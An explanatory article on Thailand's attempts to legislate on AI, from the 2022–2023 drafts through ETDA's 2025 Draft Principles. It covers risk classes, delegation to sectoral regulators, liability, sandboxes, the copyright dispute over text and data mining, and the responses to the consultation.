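# Thailand's 2025 Draft Principles of the AI Law

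## The two earlier drafts, 2022 to early 2025

The Draft Principles of the AI Law are a policy outline of what a national law on artificial intelligence in Thailand should do and who should enforce it, but they are not statutory text. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a public agency, presented them on 2 May 2025 and took comments until 9 June. A full draft Act followed on 9 July 2026, and the hearing on it closed on 14 August, according to *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

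Thailand still has no AI law. In mid-November 2026, Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reported that ETDA was still pushing for one. The cabinet must approve the bill in principle before Parliament takes it up. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) covers 39 bills that had cabinet approval by 20 October. It does not mention an AI bill, but it names only some of the 39. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026), a law firm note written while the hearing was open, estimated that enactment would take six to twenty-four months.

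The principles restarted Thailand's work on an AI law after two earlier drafts did not become law. Two public bodies had each written a draft between 2022 and 2023. One draft was meant to regulate AI services and the other to promote AI.

### Two agencies, two kinds of law and a European model

ETDA and the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE) both belong to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (the Ministry). They chose different legal forms for their drafts, which affected how quickly each could advance and how broadly it could apply.

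Parliament passes an Act before the monarch signs it. The monarch also signs a royal decree, but the cabinet issues it under powers given by an existing Act, without a vote in Parliament. *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand* (Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, 2025), a legal comparison with the European Union, describes the decree route as straightforward and prompt, but a decree can go no further than the existing Act allows.

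The drafters of both texts studied the EU's AI Act, the best-known example of risk-based regulation. Under a risk-based law, the duties attached to an AI system grow with the harm it could do, so a spam filter and a tool that scores loan applicants do not face the same rules. The EU Act has four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans these uses outright. They include manipulative systems, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits), and certain kinds of biometric categorisation and real-time biometric identification.
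- High risk: these systems may enter the market, but under heavy duties. The tier covers areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit scoring.
- Limited risk: Article 50 requires transparency, for instance telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and the like, which the Act leaves largely alone.

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. A provider (whoever develops the system or supplies it to others) must manage risks throughout the system's life, use representative data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Some deployers (organisations that use the system in their own operations) must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

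The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the EU's institutions reached provisional agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first Thai draft, which went to public hearing in October 2022, was therefore modelled on a law that was still a proposal.

### The draft royal decree of 2022

ONDE wrote the draft Royal Decree on Business Operations Using Artificial Intelligence Systems with Chula Unisearch and law scholars from Chulalongkorn University. It ran seven workshops and then a public hearing on 18 and 19 October 2022. Two researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a private policy institute, date the draft's introduction to April 2022. The cabinet would have issued the decree under the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001, according to *Thailand*, a survey of the two drafts by two Baker McKenzie lawyers, Buranatrevedhya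 and Saekow.

Its definition of AI was broad. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023), a law firm's summary, the draft defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that humans set. The definition included machine learning, logic-based systems, statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. Read literally, it covered a lot of software that few users would call AI.

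The decree sorted AI systems into three classes. The prohibited class included systems that influence people subliminally, social scoring, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The lawyers disagree about the scope of a further ban. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow say it covered AI that exploits vulnerabilities, such as those of children or disabled people, while Tilleke & Gibbins say it covered systems that access sensitive personal information like age or disability. The second version would ban far more, because many ordinary services process a user's age and very few of them exploit it.

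Article 8 defined high-risk AI as services, specified in an annex, that could discriminate unfairly or affect a person's rights and liberties. Examples included critical infrastructure, medical devices and autonomous vehicles. The third class, limited risk, covered chatbots, deepfakes and AI used for impersonation. Operators of these systems had few duties beyond disclosure to the people concerned.

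Providers of high-risk AI had to register with the authority before offering the service and maintain "appropriate measures" covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, guidance for deployers, human oversight and monitoring. A provider could write these measures itself or adopt them from an outside document. If the system did not comply, the provider had to correct it. Providers and deployers each had to follow the measures for the part under their control.

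Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that high-risk systems would also face a conformity assessment. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, who compared the draft with the EU Act duty by duty, found no such obligation. On their reading, the authority would issue a mark of compliance once a provider had registered. This is a much weaker check because registration does not involve testing the system.

The authority could fine an operator, suspend the service or order compensation, and anyone who did business without registering risked criminal liability under the Electronic Transactions Act. Foreign providers serving users in Thailand had to register and appoint a local representative, even if their service was free.

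The decree would have exempted AI supervised by specific regulators, such as the Bank of Thailand and the Securities and Exchange Commission, if their own rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict. In 2025 ETDA proposed a much larger role for sectoral regulators, which would draw up the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses.

### The draft promotion Act of 2023

ETDA developed its draft, the Act on the Promotion and Support of Artificial Intelligence Innovation, in a project with the law firm Baker McKenzie and the law faculty of Thammasat University. It was to be a separate Act with no parent statute, so Parliament would have had to pass it. The first hearing ran from 30 March to 13 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*, and a second followed in mid-2023. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler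 date the first hearing to April 2022. That is probably a year too early, because Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, whose firm worked on the project, also say the draft was introduced in early 2023.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand AI law movement* (2023) lists five subjects in the draft: a sandbox, data sharing, AI standards, contract standards and risk assessment. The main one was the sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. ETDA could waive certain laws during a test where it judged this necessary, and a separate draft notification (a subordinate rule that fills in the details of an Act) set out how businesses would enter the sandbox. The draft also provided for guidelines and methods for organisations to exchange or sell data, partly to give developers more training data. The standards were to cover matters such as data handling.

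The contract rules covered dealings between AI businesses and their customers. Operators would have to publicly disclose certain minimum terms, and the draft guarded against unfairly discriminatory clauses. A later note, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand’s draft AI law*, describes this part as templates for contractual risk that would make early-stage projects cheaper to set up.

A second draft notification dealt with risk assessment. Regulators could set criteria and methods for judging an AI system's risks, based on AI ethics principles, and certain businesses would use them as guidance. Under the decree, by contrast, a system's risk class determined whether it could be offered.

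The drafts differed most clearly on registration. The decree made it compulsory for high-risk services and backed the requirement with criminal penalties. The promotion Act encouraged businesses to register by giving registered operators access to benefits such as an advisory "AI Clinic", testing centres and training data.

The Act also allowed regulators to list AI systems that could operate only under strict supervision and with additional obligations. The list could include systems from foreign operators serving users in Thailand. ETDA could order a provider to correct a service of inadequate quality. *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, by Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, also describes a committee to set policy and standards and a fund to compensate for damage when nobody could identify an accountable party. If both drafts had passed as written, an operator of risky AI might have been on two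 lists, each under a different agency of the same ministry.

### Objections to both drafts

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the drafts. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler thought they were too light. The decree referred to "appropriate measures" but gave no concrete way to assess them, which gave businesses flexibility but reduced legal certainty. It did not require a quality management system, and it placed no obligations on a provider who decided that its own system was not high-risk. Under the EU Act, a provider who reaches that view about a system in a listed area must document the reasoning and register. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler argue that Thai regulators would therefore learn little about borderline cases, where a wrong classification is most likely. They attribute the weakness to Thailand's preparatory research, which dealt mainly with business questions, whereas the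 EU had an agency researching AI's effects on fundamental rights.

Timing explains part of this. They compared a short draft decree with a finished regulation, and the Thai drafters had left the detailed criteria and procedures to subordinate rules. That only partly excuses the draft, because a business reading it in 2022 could not have known what those rules would require.

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat argued in March 2025 that strict rules on the European pattern could hold back Thai developers and leave the country more dependent on foreign systems whose makers can afford to comply. They also thought that promoting AI was not enough by itself, since sandboxes and voluntary rules would still have to deal with bias, transparency and the misuse of personal data. They suggested a third approach that would set legal limits on high-risk uses and rely on ethical principles and sector-specific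 guidance for much of the rest.

The Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand feared that the final decree would depart from the academics' draft and follow the Ministry's preferences. Global Law Experts' *AI*, a brief legal news item, reports that both drafts were criticized for broad frameworks and burdensome rules, but it does not name the critics. At least for the promotion Act, the criticism that it was broad is easier to support than the criticism that it was burdensome, because most of the Act offered benefits to businesses.

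### Two years of voluntary rules

The drafts stalled after the hearings of 2023, most likely because the government had not chosen between them. In 2022 the National AI Committee, which the Prime Minister chairs, had resolved that the country should concentrate on encouraging innovation and keep regulation flexible. That favoured ETDA's draft, but Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat wrote in March 2025 that there was still no final decision. The national AI strategy, which the cabinet approved in July 2022, set a target of at least one AI regulation by 2027.

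In the meantime, Thailand had non-binding guidelines. The cabinet had approved ONDE's ethics guideline in February 2021. The National Science and Technology Development Agency issued another for researchers in 2022, and ETDA wrote one for executives and one for organisations using generative AI. In November 2022, ETDA and two public research bodies also set up an AI Governance Clinic to collect knowledge and make policy recommendations. By 2025 it was called the AI Governance Center (AIGC).

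UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) identifies legal gaps that the guidelines did not fill. The Personal Data Protection Act gives people rights over their data, but no explicit right to refuse an automated decision. A royal decree on digital platforms requires disclosure of key algorithmic parameters, but UNESCO found no broader legal mechanism for classifying AI by risk, holding anyone accountable for an algorithm or obtaining redress. Copyright law also did not settle whether developers may train models on protected works.

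Financial regulators began developing their own AI guidance before Thailand had a general AI law. The Securities and Exchange Commission published a framework for AI in the capital market in 2023, and the Bank of Thailand and the insurance regulator held a hearing on their own guidelines in 2025.

### Why ETDA went back to principles

At the session of 2 May 2025, ETDA explained why it was revisiting the earlier drafts, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). ETDA said the drafts had followed the EU's framework and needed review to ensure they would work in local conditions, since Thai law and the technology had both changed. It based the new principles on an analysis of gaps in existing law and a comparative study of how other countries had dealt with AI.

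A gap analysis suits a country that already has data protection law, platform rules and active financial regulators, because it shows what a new statute should add. It also weakens the case for a separate promotion Act, since most of the 2025 principles' measures to support innovation could go ahead without new legislation, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Other gaps did call for a change in the law. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* gives the example of transport regulations that do not provide for autonomous vehicles. In the same report, Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, argues that after years of relying on guidelines, Thailand needs a law to manage AI's effects.

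Accounts differ on what happened to the two drafts. Norton Rose Fulbright writes that regulators held the 2025 hearing to merge them, and a Bangkok Post report says the two "will be combined" to form the basis of the law. Tilleke & Gibbins mentions only revisiting and refining them.

The principles merge the two earlier drafts in purpose, putting regulation and promotion under one planned Act. They take the classes of prohibited and high-risk AI from ONDE's decree and the sandbox from ETDA's draft. But "merger" is misleading as a description of the drafting, because ETDA presented an outline to the public rather than combining two sets of articles. It also changed some of what it inherited. The decree had specified its prohibited and high-risk uses itself, whereas the principles left those lists to regulators.

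## What the 2025 principles proposed

ETDA organised the principles into five parts: risk-based requirements, support for innovation, general principles, the regulator, and enforcement. It published the Thai text on the government's consultation portal, but the description below relies on summaries by law firms and news outlets, and on the Copyright Alliance's *Public Consultation on (Draft) Principles of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a submission from an American group representing copyright owners. These sources describe the same overall design but differ on details that could decide a dispute, such as when a company must tell people that AI has affected them.

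### Risk classes without lists

The Thaiger reported that the draft principles divided AI into three classes: prohibited, high-risk and general use. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, prohibited systems are those whose harm no precaution can mitigate. High-risk systems may affect fundamental rights or public safety, but companies can still offer them under strict duties. The draft has no class between high-risk and general use, and critics objected that medium-risk uses would go without safeguards, as Tun-atiruj reported in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* (2025).

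Each sectoral regulator would list the prohibited and high-risk uses for its own industry in subordinate rules. The Act itself would not list any. A central enforcement agency would coordinate the regulators and cover any area without one. MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025), a summary of ETDA's official statement, also describes this delegation.

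ETDA reasoned that regulators know the risks in their own industries best. A health regulator can distinguish software that sorts appointment requests from software that reads scans, and judge which could injure a patient. Regulators can also change a subordinate rule without going back to Parliament, which matters when new kinds of AI appear every few months. Some, including the securities regulator, already had their own AI guidance.

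A company could read the whole Act on the day it took effect and still not know whether its product was banned, restricted or free of extra duties. It would have to wait for a regulator to decide, and the published summaries mention no deadline. Under the 2022 draft decree, a company could have checked its product against lists in the text, at least for prohibited uses and for the high-risk services in the annex.

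Separate lists could also contradict each other. The later draft Act still lets each regulator start the process of designating high-risk AI in its sector. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that without a common threshold, regulators could treat the same capability as high-risk in one sector but not in another (BSA, 2026). For example, a bank might approve loans using a model that predicts people's income, while a landlord uses the same model to choose tenants. The financial regulator could list the first use, but the second has no obvious regulator, so the central agency would have to notice it and act. BSA asked for a single list of uses under a central authority.

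Letting sectoral regulators define high-risk AI is easier to defend than letting them define prohibited AI. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on where someone uses it, and sectoral regulators know their own industries. Subliminal manipulation is objectionable in any industry, so Parliament could ban it without a regulator's help. Prohibiting a system also has more serious consequences. Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that the law might make using prohibited AI a crime, in which case a regulator's list would determine what counts as criminal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the 2026 draft Act names some prohibited uses itself and leaves high-risk AI to royal decree.

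### Duties for providers and deployers of high-risk AI

Once a regulator had listed a system as high-risk, its provider would have three main duties, as Tilleke & Gibbins set them out:

- Manage risks under a recognised framework. The examples were ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency.
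- Appoint a legal representative in Thailand, if the provider is based abroad, and notify the enforcement agency of the appointment.
- Report serious incidents to the enforcement agency.

*New AI law wins government support* (2025), a Bangkok Post report carried by The Phuket News, adds that agencies would use the incident reports to improve regulation. It describes a duty for any overseas company providing AI services in Thailand to appoint a local representative, while Tilleke & Gibbins described this duty as applying only to high-risk AI.

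Deployers would have to have a human oversee the system, keep logs of its operation for a certain period and make sure the input data was of good quality. Global Law Experts also lists an assessment of potential impacts. If the AI caused harm, the deployer would have to cooperate with the investigation.

The accounts differ most on the duty to notify people. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, individuals would have to be notified whenever the system may affect their rights or interests. According to The Phuket News, the deployer would have to tell people when its AI has caused them damage. Under the first version, a job applicant would learn that AI was assessing the application, perhaps in time to object. The second would help only people the system had already harmed, and only if the deployer recognised that its AI was the cause.

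### Why missing a standard would not itself be a violation

The risk-management duty would mostly take effect through liability for harm. A provider that failed to follow the prescribed standard would not automatically have broken the law, but if the failure caused harm, the provider could be liable for a wrongful act, roughly equivalent to a tort in common-law countries. ETDA tied the standard to a duty of care so that judges would have a clearer basis for their decisions and agencies would have a reference for enforcement.

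Suppose two companies sell software that reads chest X-rays. The standard they follow calls for testing it on images from older machines, but both skip that test. The first company's customers all have new machines and nothing goes wrong, so it owes nobody compensation. The second company's software misses a tumour on an image from an old machine. The patient can use the standard as evidence of what a competent provider would have done, and argue that the test would have exposed the fault. The claim is much weaker if the software would have passed the test and missed the tumour anyway, because compensation requires that skipping the test led to the harm.

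The recommended frameworks leave providers some freedom in how they manage risk. A small developer with a sound method of its own would not be in breach just because that method differed from ISO's. Regulators could also update the frameworks without automatically putting companies that were slow to adapt in breach.

The weakness of liability is that it applies only after harm has occurred and someone has brought a claim. Companies also hold most of the evidence. A patient, for example, is unlikely to know which tests a software developer skipped. The deployer's logs and its duty to cooperate with investigations would help if the injured person could get access to the resulting information. It is unclear from the published summaries whether a provider that had fully followed the standard could still be liable.

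Tilleke & Gibbins described a similar test for deployers, who could be liable if their use of the AI fell below the standard of care expected of professionals. Liability under both tests depends on what the company did or failed to do, whereas the 2026 draft Act would impose strict liability for damage from violations.

### Contracts, decisions and errors made by AI

ETDA also proposed general rules on the legal status of what AI systems do. Under the first, nobody could refuse to recognise a contract or an administrative decision merely because AI had produced it without human involvement, unless a specific provision allowed the refusal. If a licensing office's software renewed a permit, for example, the office could not later reject the renewal merely because no official had looked at it. Tilleke & Gibbins called this principle "nondiscrimination", but it concerns equal treatment of automated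 and human acts and does not protect people from biased systems.

Under the next rule, AI is a tool with no legal personality, so its acts always belong to a person or an organisation. Developers and users could not escape responsibility just by arguing that the system had behaved unpredictably, a defence that would give the most legal protection to owners of the least predictable systems.

There was one exception, for unforeseeable errors in transactions. Imagine a clinic whose purchasing system orders 10,000 boxes of gloves in place of 10. As Tilleke & Gibbins described the exception, the order would not bind the clinic if two conditions held:

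- The clinic could not reasonably have foreseen what the system did.
- The supplier knew, or could have known, that the order was an error of this kind.

A supplier that had sold the clinic 10 boxes every month for three years would have trouble rebutting an argument based on its own sales records. A wholesaler that had never dealt with the clinic and often received orders of that size could probably enforce the contract. The clinic would also lose the exception if its system had misread quantities before and nobody had fixed the problem.

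The Phuket News worded the second condition more strictly, requiring that the other party actually knew the clinic could not predict the act. The difference would matter most when both sides use software. If the supplier's system accepted the order automatically, no employee would have known about it, and the clinic would have to pay. Under the "could have known" version, the sales records might be enough to release the clinic. The Thaiger's shorter summary leaves out the other party's knowledge. Without that condition, any owner of an unpredictable system could claim the exception, which would undo much of the rule that people answer for their AI.

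ETDA was also considering three rights for individuals: to know that an organisation is using AI, to get an explanation of how the AI reached a decision, and to contest the decision, possibly before a human. Norton Rose Fulbright described these as rights that anyone subject to an AI-driven decision must have. Tilleke & Gibbins, writing four months earlier, said they were still under consideration and might apply only to high-risk AI. Global Law Experts also ties them to high-risk AI. If that limit stayed, these rights too would apply only to systems on the regulators' lists.

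### Copyright, the sandbox and labels

To help developers obtain data, the principles mainly proposed a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that permits copying works for automated analysis, including AI training. Thailand's Copyright Act has no fair-use exception for this purpose, and Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that developers therefore face a heavier burden in clearing rights and a higher risk of lawsuits. Singapore and Japan already had exceptions for AI training.

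ETDA modelled the exception on the European approach. According to the Copyright Alliance, which opposed the proposal, a developer would need lawful access to the work, and the exception would not cover commercial mining if the copyright owner had expressly reserved its rights or if a licence for mining the work was available. Tilleke & Gibbins mentioned only the reservation of rights. The licence condition could narrow the exception considerably, because a publisher that sold such licences would not also have to reserve its rights.

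A new copyright exception would probably need legislation, unlike most of the innovation measures. It was still unsettled a year later. In May 2026, a joint letter to the Minister of Culture, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), said its signatories understood that a working group might be about to propose one.

The sandbox would let companies test AI in real conditions under an agreement with the agency in charge. Participants could reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project served the public interest. For instance, a participant might use a hospital's old appointment records to train a system that predicts missed visits, although the patients gave their details only to book a doctor. The Thaiger reported that strict conditions would apply.

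A safe harbour would protect participants who acted in good faith from penalties for harm during the trial, but not from civil claims. If the appointment system cancelled a patient's scan by mistake and the delay caused injury, the authorities would not punish the developer, but the patient could still sue for damages. This division seems sensible, because the state can waive its own penalties to encourage a trial, but waiving damages would leave injured patients to bear their own losses.

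ETDA also wanted companies that generate content with AI to label it or otherwise inform consumers. This duty appears to apply at every risk level, so an advertising agency might have to label a synthetic photograph even if its image generator were not classed as high-risk. Norton Rose Fulbright added that the law might include technical measures to trace and watermark synthetic media, because of concerns about deepfakes and disinformation that threaten national security or elections.

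### Who would enforce the law, and how

ETDA wanted its existing governance centre, the AIGC, to oversee the law's implementation instead of a new regulator. Most of the AIGC's tasks were supportive: research on AI governance, advice to organisations, help with sandboxes, statistics on Thailand's AI readiness and cooperation with foreign bodies. The Thaiger reported that it would also coordinate enforcement. The AIGC had spent its first years giving advice, so it would need investigators and lawyers for this work. The Thaiger also reported that the government would form two committees, one to issue frameworks and policies and one to monitor AI risks. Tilleke & Gibbins did not mention the committees.

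The enforcement powers would go step by step:

1. The enforcement agency and the relevant sectoral regulator jointly order a provider or deployer to stop offering or using prohibited or high-risk AI.
2. If the company does not comply and the service runs on a digital platform, the authorities order the platform to remove it or block access.
3. If the service runs elsewhere, or the platform does not comply, the regulators work with the Ministry to have internet service providers block access within Thailand.

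Officials could seize physical products, such as toys or cameras, that contain prohibited AI, and could enter premises to do so.

High-risk AI is lawful, so an order to stop using it needs another reason. Global Law Experts refers to "misused" high-risk AI, which suggests that a regulator would have to find a problem with how a company offered or used the system. Blocking by internet providers was still under consultation, according to the same article. Penalties were also under review and could include fines, administrative measures or the loss of innovation support. ETDA was exploring criminal penalties for misusing generative AI to make deepfakes or election misinformation.

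### A foreign credit-scoring system in a Thai bank

For example, if a company in Singapore supplied a bank in Bangkok with a system that scores applicants for personal loans, the company would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

Neither could tell from the Act whether the system was high-risk. The EU AI Act itself lists credit scoring as high-risk, but under the principles they would have to wait for the Bank of Thailand to decide. The central bank released draft AI guidelines for financial firms in June 2025, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines For Financial Service Providers* (2025) gives loan approval as an example of a use that needs human oversight. The guidelines also call for explainable results, checks on the quality of training data, and a way for customers to bypass AI features. Given these concerns, the bank might well list credit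 scoring as high-risk, but the guidelines do not.

If it does, the Singapore company must manage risks under a recognised framework, appoint a representative in Thailand and report serious incidents. The bank must then have staff oversee the scoring, keep logs, check the data it feeds in and notify applicants. The 2022 draft decree might have exempted the bank's system, but the principles would bring it under the Act, and the central bank would decide which uses were high-risk.

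The company then releases an update that treats a month without income as a sign of unemployment. Over six weeks, the system rejects several hundred market traders and freelancers who would have qualified before. The company had not tested the update on people with irregular earnings, although its risk-management framework called for such a test.

Skipping the test was not itself a violation. But one trader borrowed the same amount from another lender at a higher rate and can calculate the loss. The trader could argue that a competent provider would have run the test and caught the error. The bank might also be liable if its logs showed approvals for self-employed applicants falling sharply and nobody investigated. Neither company could defend itself by saying the AI acted unpredictably. A trader who was refused a loan but suffered no measurable loss would find it harder to win in court,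 and would benefit more from the proposed rights to an explanation and a human review.

The exception for unforeseeable errors concerns whether a transaction binds someone, so it would not help here. It could help the bank if the system instead approved a loan of 5 million baht for an applicant who had asked for 50,000. The bank would have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the error and that the applicant knew or could have known about it. The applicant's request for 50,000 baht would be strong evidence of the second point.

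The two companies could have tried the update in a sandbox first. They might have been allowed to train it on the bank's old card-payment records if they could show that better scoring for people without payslips served the public interest. If they acted in good faith, the authorities would not have penalised them for the wrongful rejections, but the trader could still have claimed damages.

If the faulty system stayed in use, the enforcement agency and the Bank of Thailand could order the company to stop supplying it and the bank to stop using it. The order to the bank would probably be enough, since the Bank of Thailand already supervises it. Blocking would matter more if the Singapore company also offered credit scores directly to Thai consumers through an app and ignored the order. The authorities could then tell the app store to remove the app and, if that failed, have internet providers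 block the service.

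## The 2025 hearing, the responses and the missed cabinet date

ETDA explained the principles at the session on 2 May 2025 and opened them to online comment about a week later, on 9 May according to Digital Policy Alert.

Sources disagree about when the hearing closed. Tilleke & Gibbins reported a deadline of 9 June, and a Bangkok Post report in The Phuket News said on 15 June that the consultation had ended on 9 June. Digital Policy Alert dates the close to 23 June. The later date is probably right. One trade association addressed comments to ETDA on 18 June, and the Copyright Alliance dated its submission 23 June and cited the government's hearing page as it appeared on 20 June. ETDA most likely extended the hearing by two weeks, although these submissions do not prove that it was still accepting comments.

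### The government's case

Wisit Wisitsora-at, the Ministry's permanent secretary, said the government was ready to support the principles because they would put all AI developers and service providers under the same rules. He wanted the law to draw Thais into AI and said it was not meant to hamper investment. To show what AI could do, he told the Bangkok Post that some ministries were using it to shut down 3,000 illegal websites a day, compared with 3,000 a week by hand. This example supports ministries' use of AI but has little bearing on whether Thailand needs an AI law. If anything, a system that fast could also close lawful websites by mistake, and their owners would need a way to object.

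Sak Segkhoonthod, the ETDA adviser, argued more directly that guidelines alone were no longer enough. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reports that ETDA had proposed governing AI at four levels, including cooperation with other countries, policy by sectoral regulators and practical tools for companies. The Thaiger adds the fourth, AI literacy for individuals. Sak did not expect a law to replace the guidelines. ETDA planned to release up to 50 guidelines, tools or checklists on subjects such as buying AI systems and redesigning jobs.

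According to The Thaiger, feedback from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, supported the balance between prohibiting harmful uses and promoting innovation. It is hard to judge how significant this support was, because the report does not break the 80 down by type or give the number that backed each proposal. The principles also contained no list of prohibited uses, so a company could approve of the balance while assuming that its own products would not be prohibited.

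The published record leans towards industry. The outside commentators in The Thaiger's report all work for technology companies, and the detailed submissions came from trade associations. Those raising other concerns included critics in Tun-atiruj's report, who worried about privacy and medium-risk uses. Cofact, a Thai fact-checking group, made proposals on AI and news in June 2025, but addressed them to UNESCO, not ETDA. Patients, borrowers and job applicants, whom the rules on high-risk AI are supposed to protect, are almost absent from the record.

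### Regulators, definitions and thresholds

Some of the 80 organisations doubted that sectoral regulators were ready to supervise AI efficiently. This objection was central because ETDA's design relied on those regulators to write the lists. The financial regulators had already started on AI guidance, but the transport rules did not provide for autonomous vehicles. The central agency was to cover industries without a regulator, but that would not help an industry whose regulator had no staff able to assess a model.

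Respondents also raised AI sovereignty, broadly a country's ability to develop and control the AI it depends on. The Thaiger reported that common guidelines for benchmarking Thai language models were under consideration. Benchmarks would help a Thai hospital or ministry compare a local model with a foreign one.

Pochara Arayakarnkul, chief executive of the consulting firm Bluebik Group, warned that the law's definition of AI could have significant implications. For example, the definition in the 2022 draft decree included statistical methods, so it could have covered a shop's sales forecast. He also said that AI governance had to consider several dimensions of risk because industries adopt AI differently. This supports ETDA's decision to leave the lists to regulators.

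Touchapon Kraisingkorn, head of AI Labs at the software company Amity Group, wanted objective criteria for prohibited and high-risk AI, such as the number of users and the potential damage. A company could then estimate how its AI would be classified before a regulator published anything, and two regulators would be less likely to classify the same system differently.

The number of users would be a poor measure on its own. A recipe chatbot may have five million users and do little harm, while software that calculates drug doses in three hospitals could kill someone. Potential damage is the better measure but harder to make objective, because someone has to estimate how often the software will be wrong and how often a nurse will notice the error. A shared method for making that estimate would have addressed part of the concern that regulators were unprepared.

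### Small firms, foreign rules and labels

Touchapon also proposed lighter compliance tiers for small and medium-sized firms, regardless of age. A rule limited to start-ups would miss a small software company that has been trading for 20 years. He also recommended a certification programme for AI auditors and a portal for AI incidents. The principles already required providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to the enforcement agency, so a portal would mainly make incidents public. Other companies could then learn from a failure without waiting for the agency to change its rules.

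ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025), submitted on 18 June, defended the interests of small developers. The association wanted liability to rest with whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. A three-person company that builds a tutoring app on a large company's model would then be liable for how it describes the app to parents, but not for a flaw in the model's training that it could not have found. The principles distinguished providers from deployers, but that does not settle this case, because both the app company and the model company supply AI to others.

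The association also asked for affordable access to AI, funding and tax credits for research, and compliance rules that do not expose trade secrets. Most of its ten recommendations would suit almost any country's AI policy. It did not comment on the sectoral lists, which would probably affect its members more than any other part of the law.

BSA, a software association, submitted its response on 7 June. It asked for a risk-based approach that matched other countries' rules and concentrated on high-risk uses. According to its later submission on the draft Act, it had met the Ministry and ETDA on 7 May. ETDA had already proposed much of the international alignment BSA wanted, since the principles referred providers to ISO and NIST frameworks. A company that already followed one of these frameworks for customers abroad would have had less to change in Thailand.

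On labelling, Touchapon suggested starting with a voluntary programme and phasing in requirements, so that efforts against deepfakes and misinformation did not unduly burden industry. A voluntary scheme would attract companies already inclined to be honest, which limits its use against deception. Someone making a fraudulent video would also ignore the compulsory scheme that ETDA had proposed, but it would bind advertisers and publishers who would rather not label their content.

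BSA supported standards for content provenance, the technical records of a file's origin and alterations. These records can help a newsroom check a photograph even if it has no visible label. Cofact's *Summary of Proposals for the UNESCO* (2025) called for a warning system for disinformation and deepfakes, and for cooperation with media organisations on using AI to check facts.

### The dispute over text and data mining

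The clearest disagreement was over copyright. BSA, whose members in 2026 included Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for a text and data mining exception, while the Copyright Alliance asked ETDA to withdraw its proposed exception.

One argument for a copyright exception is that clearing rights under Thai law is burdensome, since a large training set may contain works by millions of people. Managing IP's *Copyright challenges in AI model training under Thailand’s legal framework*, a sponsored legal article, warns that legal uncertainty may hinder innovation and international collaboration.

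The Copyright Alliance replied that developers can license the works they need. It listed licensing deals and programmes involving the publisher Elsevier, the image library Getty Images, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. It argued that an exception would make creators subsidise AI companies whose products may then compete with their work. It also pointed out that a photo library can pass on the consent of the people in its pictures, while a developer copying the same pictures under an exception would have to get each person's consent separately. Instead of an exception, it wanted Thailand to require licences and records of the works used in training.

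ETDA had included safeguards, and the Alliance criticized each one. It said that requiring lawful access to a work would not help when somebody posts a pirated novel on an open website and an AI company's software collects it. Publishers might respond by moving more material behind paywalls.

Letting owners reserve their rights would reverse the basic rule of copyright, under which the user must ask first. The Alliance argued that this would also breach Article 5 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids making protection depend on formalities. There were also practical problems. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors not to copy its pages, but the request applies to the web address and does not cover copies of the work on other sites. It may also keep the page out of search results. If a developer has already trained a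 model on a book, a later reservation does little, because removing the book's influence from the model is difficult.

These practical objections are stronger than the argument from existing licences. Elsevier and Getty sell mining licences, so they would have kept control of their catalogues under the licence condition that the Alliance described. Authors who offer no licence and do not know that they need to reserve their rights would be the most exposed. Many of them gain little from the licensing market today either, since a developer is unlikely to negotiate with each blogger or short-story writer.

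Cofact took a less absolute position than the Alliance. It wanted either an opt-out or a licensing requirement, so that news producers could stop developers from training language models on their articles without permission.

The argument continued in a working group on AI and copyright, which ETDA ran and BSA contributed to. On 12 May 2026, 13 organisations that had heard the group might propose an exception wrote to the Minister of Culture to oppose it. Their letter, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works*, showed that the opposition was by then not just American. The signatories included international publishing, music and film bodies, the Thai Writers Association, Thailand's federation of film associations and its record industry group.

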